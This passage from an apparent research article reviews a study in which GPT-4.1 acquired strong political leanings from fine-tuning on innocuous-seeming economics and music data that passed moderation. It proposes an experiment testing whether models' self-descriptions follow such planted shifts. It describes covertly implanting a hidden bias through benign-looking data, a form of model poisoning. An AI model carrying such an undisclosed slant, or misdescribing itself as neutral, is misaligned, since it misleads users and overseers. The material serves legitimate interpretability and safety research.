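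The size of the difference probably matters too. Harmful training raised the trivia models' measured harm tenfold, through hundreds of examples that all pushed in the same direction. Ordinary assistants differ in smaller and less consistent ways, and their developers have usually trained them on similar descriptions of what an assistant is. Models may therefore be able to report the effects of strong recent training but not these ordinary differences. No study has varied the strength of a planted trait and applied the generic-subject control at each step, which would show how weak a trait can be before self-reports start to fail.

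### Fine-tuning that changes a model's politics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (July 2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, gave GPT-4.1 political leanings by fine-tuning it on small sets of questions and answers that didn't mention politics directly. (This is not the Graham of the moral foundations studies.) One set had 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose, and mentioned no parties or politicians. Another had 100 questions about musical taste, in which the right-coded answers preferred country music and the left-coded ones preferred pop and hip-hop. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

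The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test. Negative scores are economically left and socially libertarian.

| Fine-tuning data | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic style | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Right-leaning economics, chat style | +1.38 | −5.95 |
| Balanced economics, academic style | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic style | −10.00 | −9.49 |
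| Right-coded music | +3.38 | +6.10 |
| Left-coded music | −9.63 | −8.82 |

The most striking result came from music, with a shift of almost 12 points on the economic axis and 14 on the social one. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the same model went from agreeing most with the Greens to agreeing most with the far-right AfD. The music answers express some social attitudes (one recommends songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy" for children), but they don't mention taxes or immigration.

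The balanced economics set moved the model slightly further right than the right-leaning set in the same academic style, so the shift from −8.38 to −4.00 on this test can't be due to the right-leaning slant alone. It may come from the subject or the academic style. The two sets differ more clearly on the researchers' other measures. A judge model scored free-text answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left) on ten subjects outside the training data. The right-leaning set lowered the average score by 0.20, and the balanced set lowered it by 0.05.

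These models are nearly ideal for testing stated labels because they share one origin but differ widely in their measured positions. However, Graham and colleagues measured only those positions and don't report asking the models what they call themselves. It is therefore unknown whether the model trained on country music would call itself conservative or keep describing itself as neutral.

### An experiment on labels

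The missing experiment would need the original model and the fine-tuned versions above, including the balanced one. In a new conversation each time, the researcher would ask every version to place itself on a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative), and then ask the same question about AI assistants in general. The quantity of interest is

self-specific shift = (S₁ − S₀) − (G₁ − G₀)

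where S is the label the model gives itself, G the label it gives assistants in general, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after fine-tuning.

Suppose a model rates both itself and assistants in general at 4.0 before it is trained on right-coded music. If it then rates itself 5.6 and assistants in general 4.2, the self-specific shift is 1.4, which suggests that the self-rating followed the model's own change. If the two ratings are 5.6 and 5.4, the shift is only 0.2, and the model has mostly changed how it describes all assistants or how it uses the scale. If it still rates itself 4.0 while its positions have moved to the right, its trained self-description has not followed the change in its politics.

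Several details could mislead the researcher:

- The scale should avoid the words "left" and "right". Models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose right over left in questions about physical directions, and left-trained models less likely. A similar preference for a word could move a self-placement without any self-knowledge.
- A model that has moved right may see everyone else as further left, which would lower G and exaggerate the self-specific shift. Asking it to place the Democratic and Republican parties as well would reveal whether its whole scale has moved.
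- Denials of having political views should again count as results, because fine-tuning may make them more or less common.
- Each version needs several separate training runs, since one run may have quirks of its own.

The researcher could also vary the proportion of left-leaning training data. When Graham and colleagues mixed the left-leaning economics set with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the model's leftward shift roughly halved. If the label tracks the model's positions, it should move less in that version than in the one trained on the economics set alone. The researcher could then train the models back towards their original positions and check whether the label returns at the same pace as the positions or ahead of them, as the smaller trivia models' self-ratings did.

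The test would require modest resources, since the political training sets are public and contain at most a few hundred examples each. The fine-tuned models are not public, so another team would have to train its own. GPT-4.1 is the natural starting point because its shifts were large. In Gemma 3 12B, training on right-leaning economics moved the judged lean of free-text answers by only 0.04, and a change that small might not show up in a label even if the model could report it.
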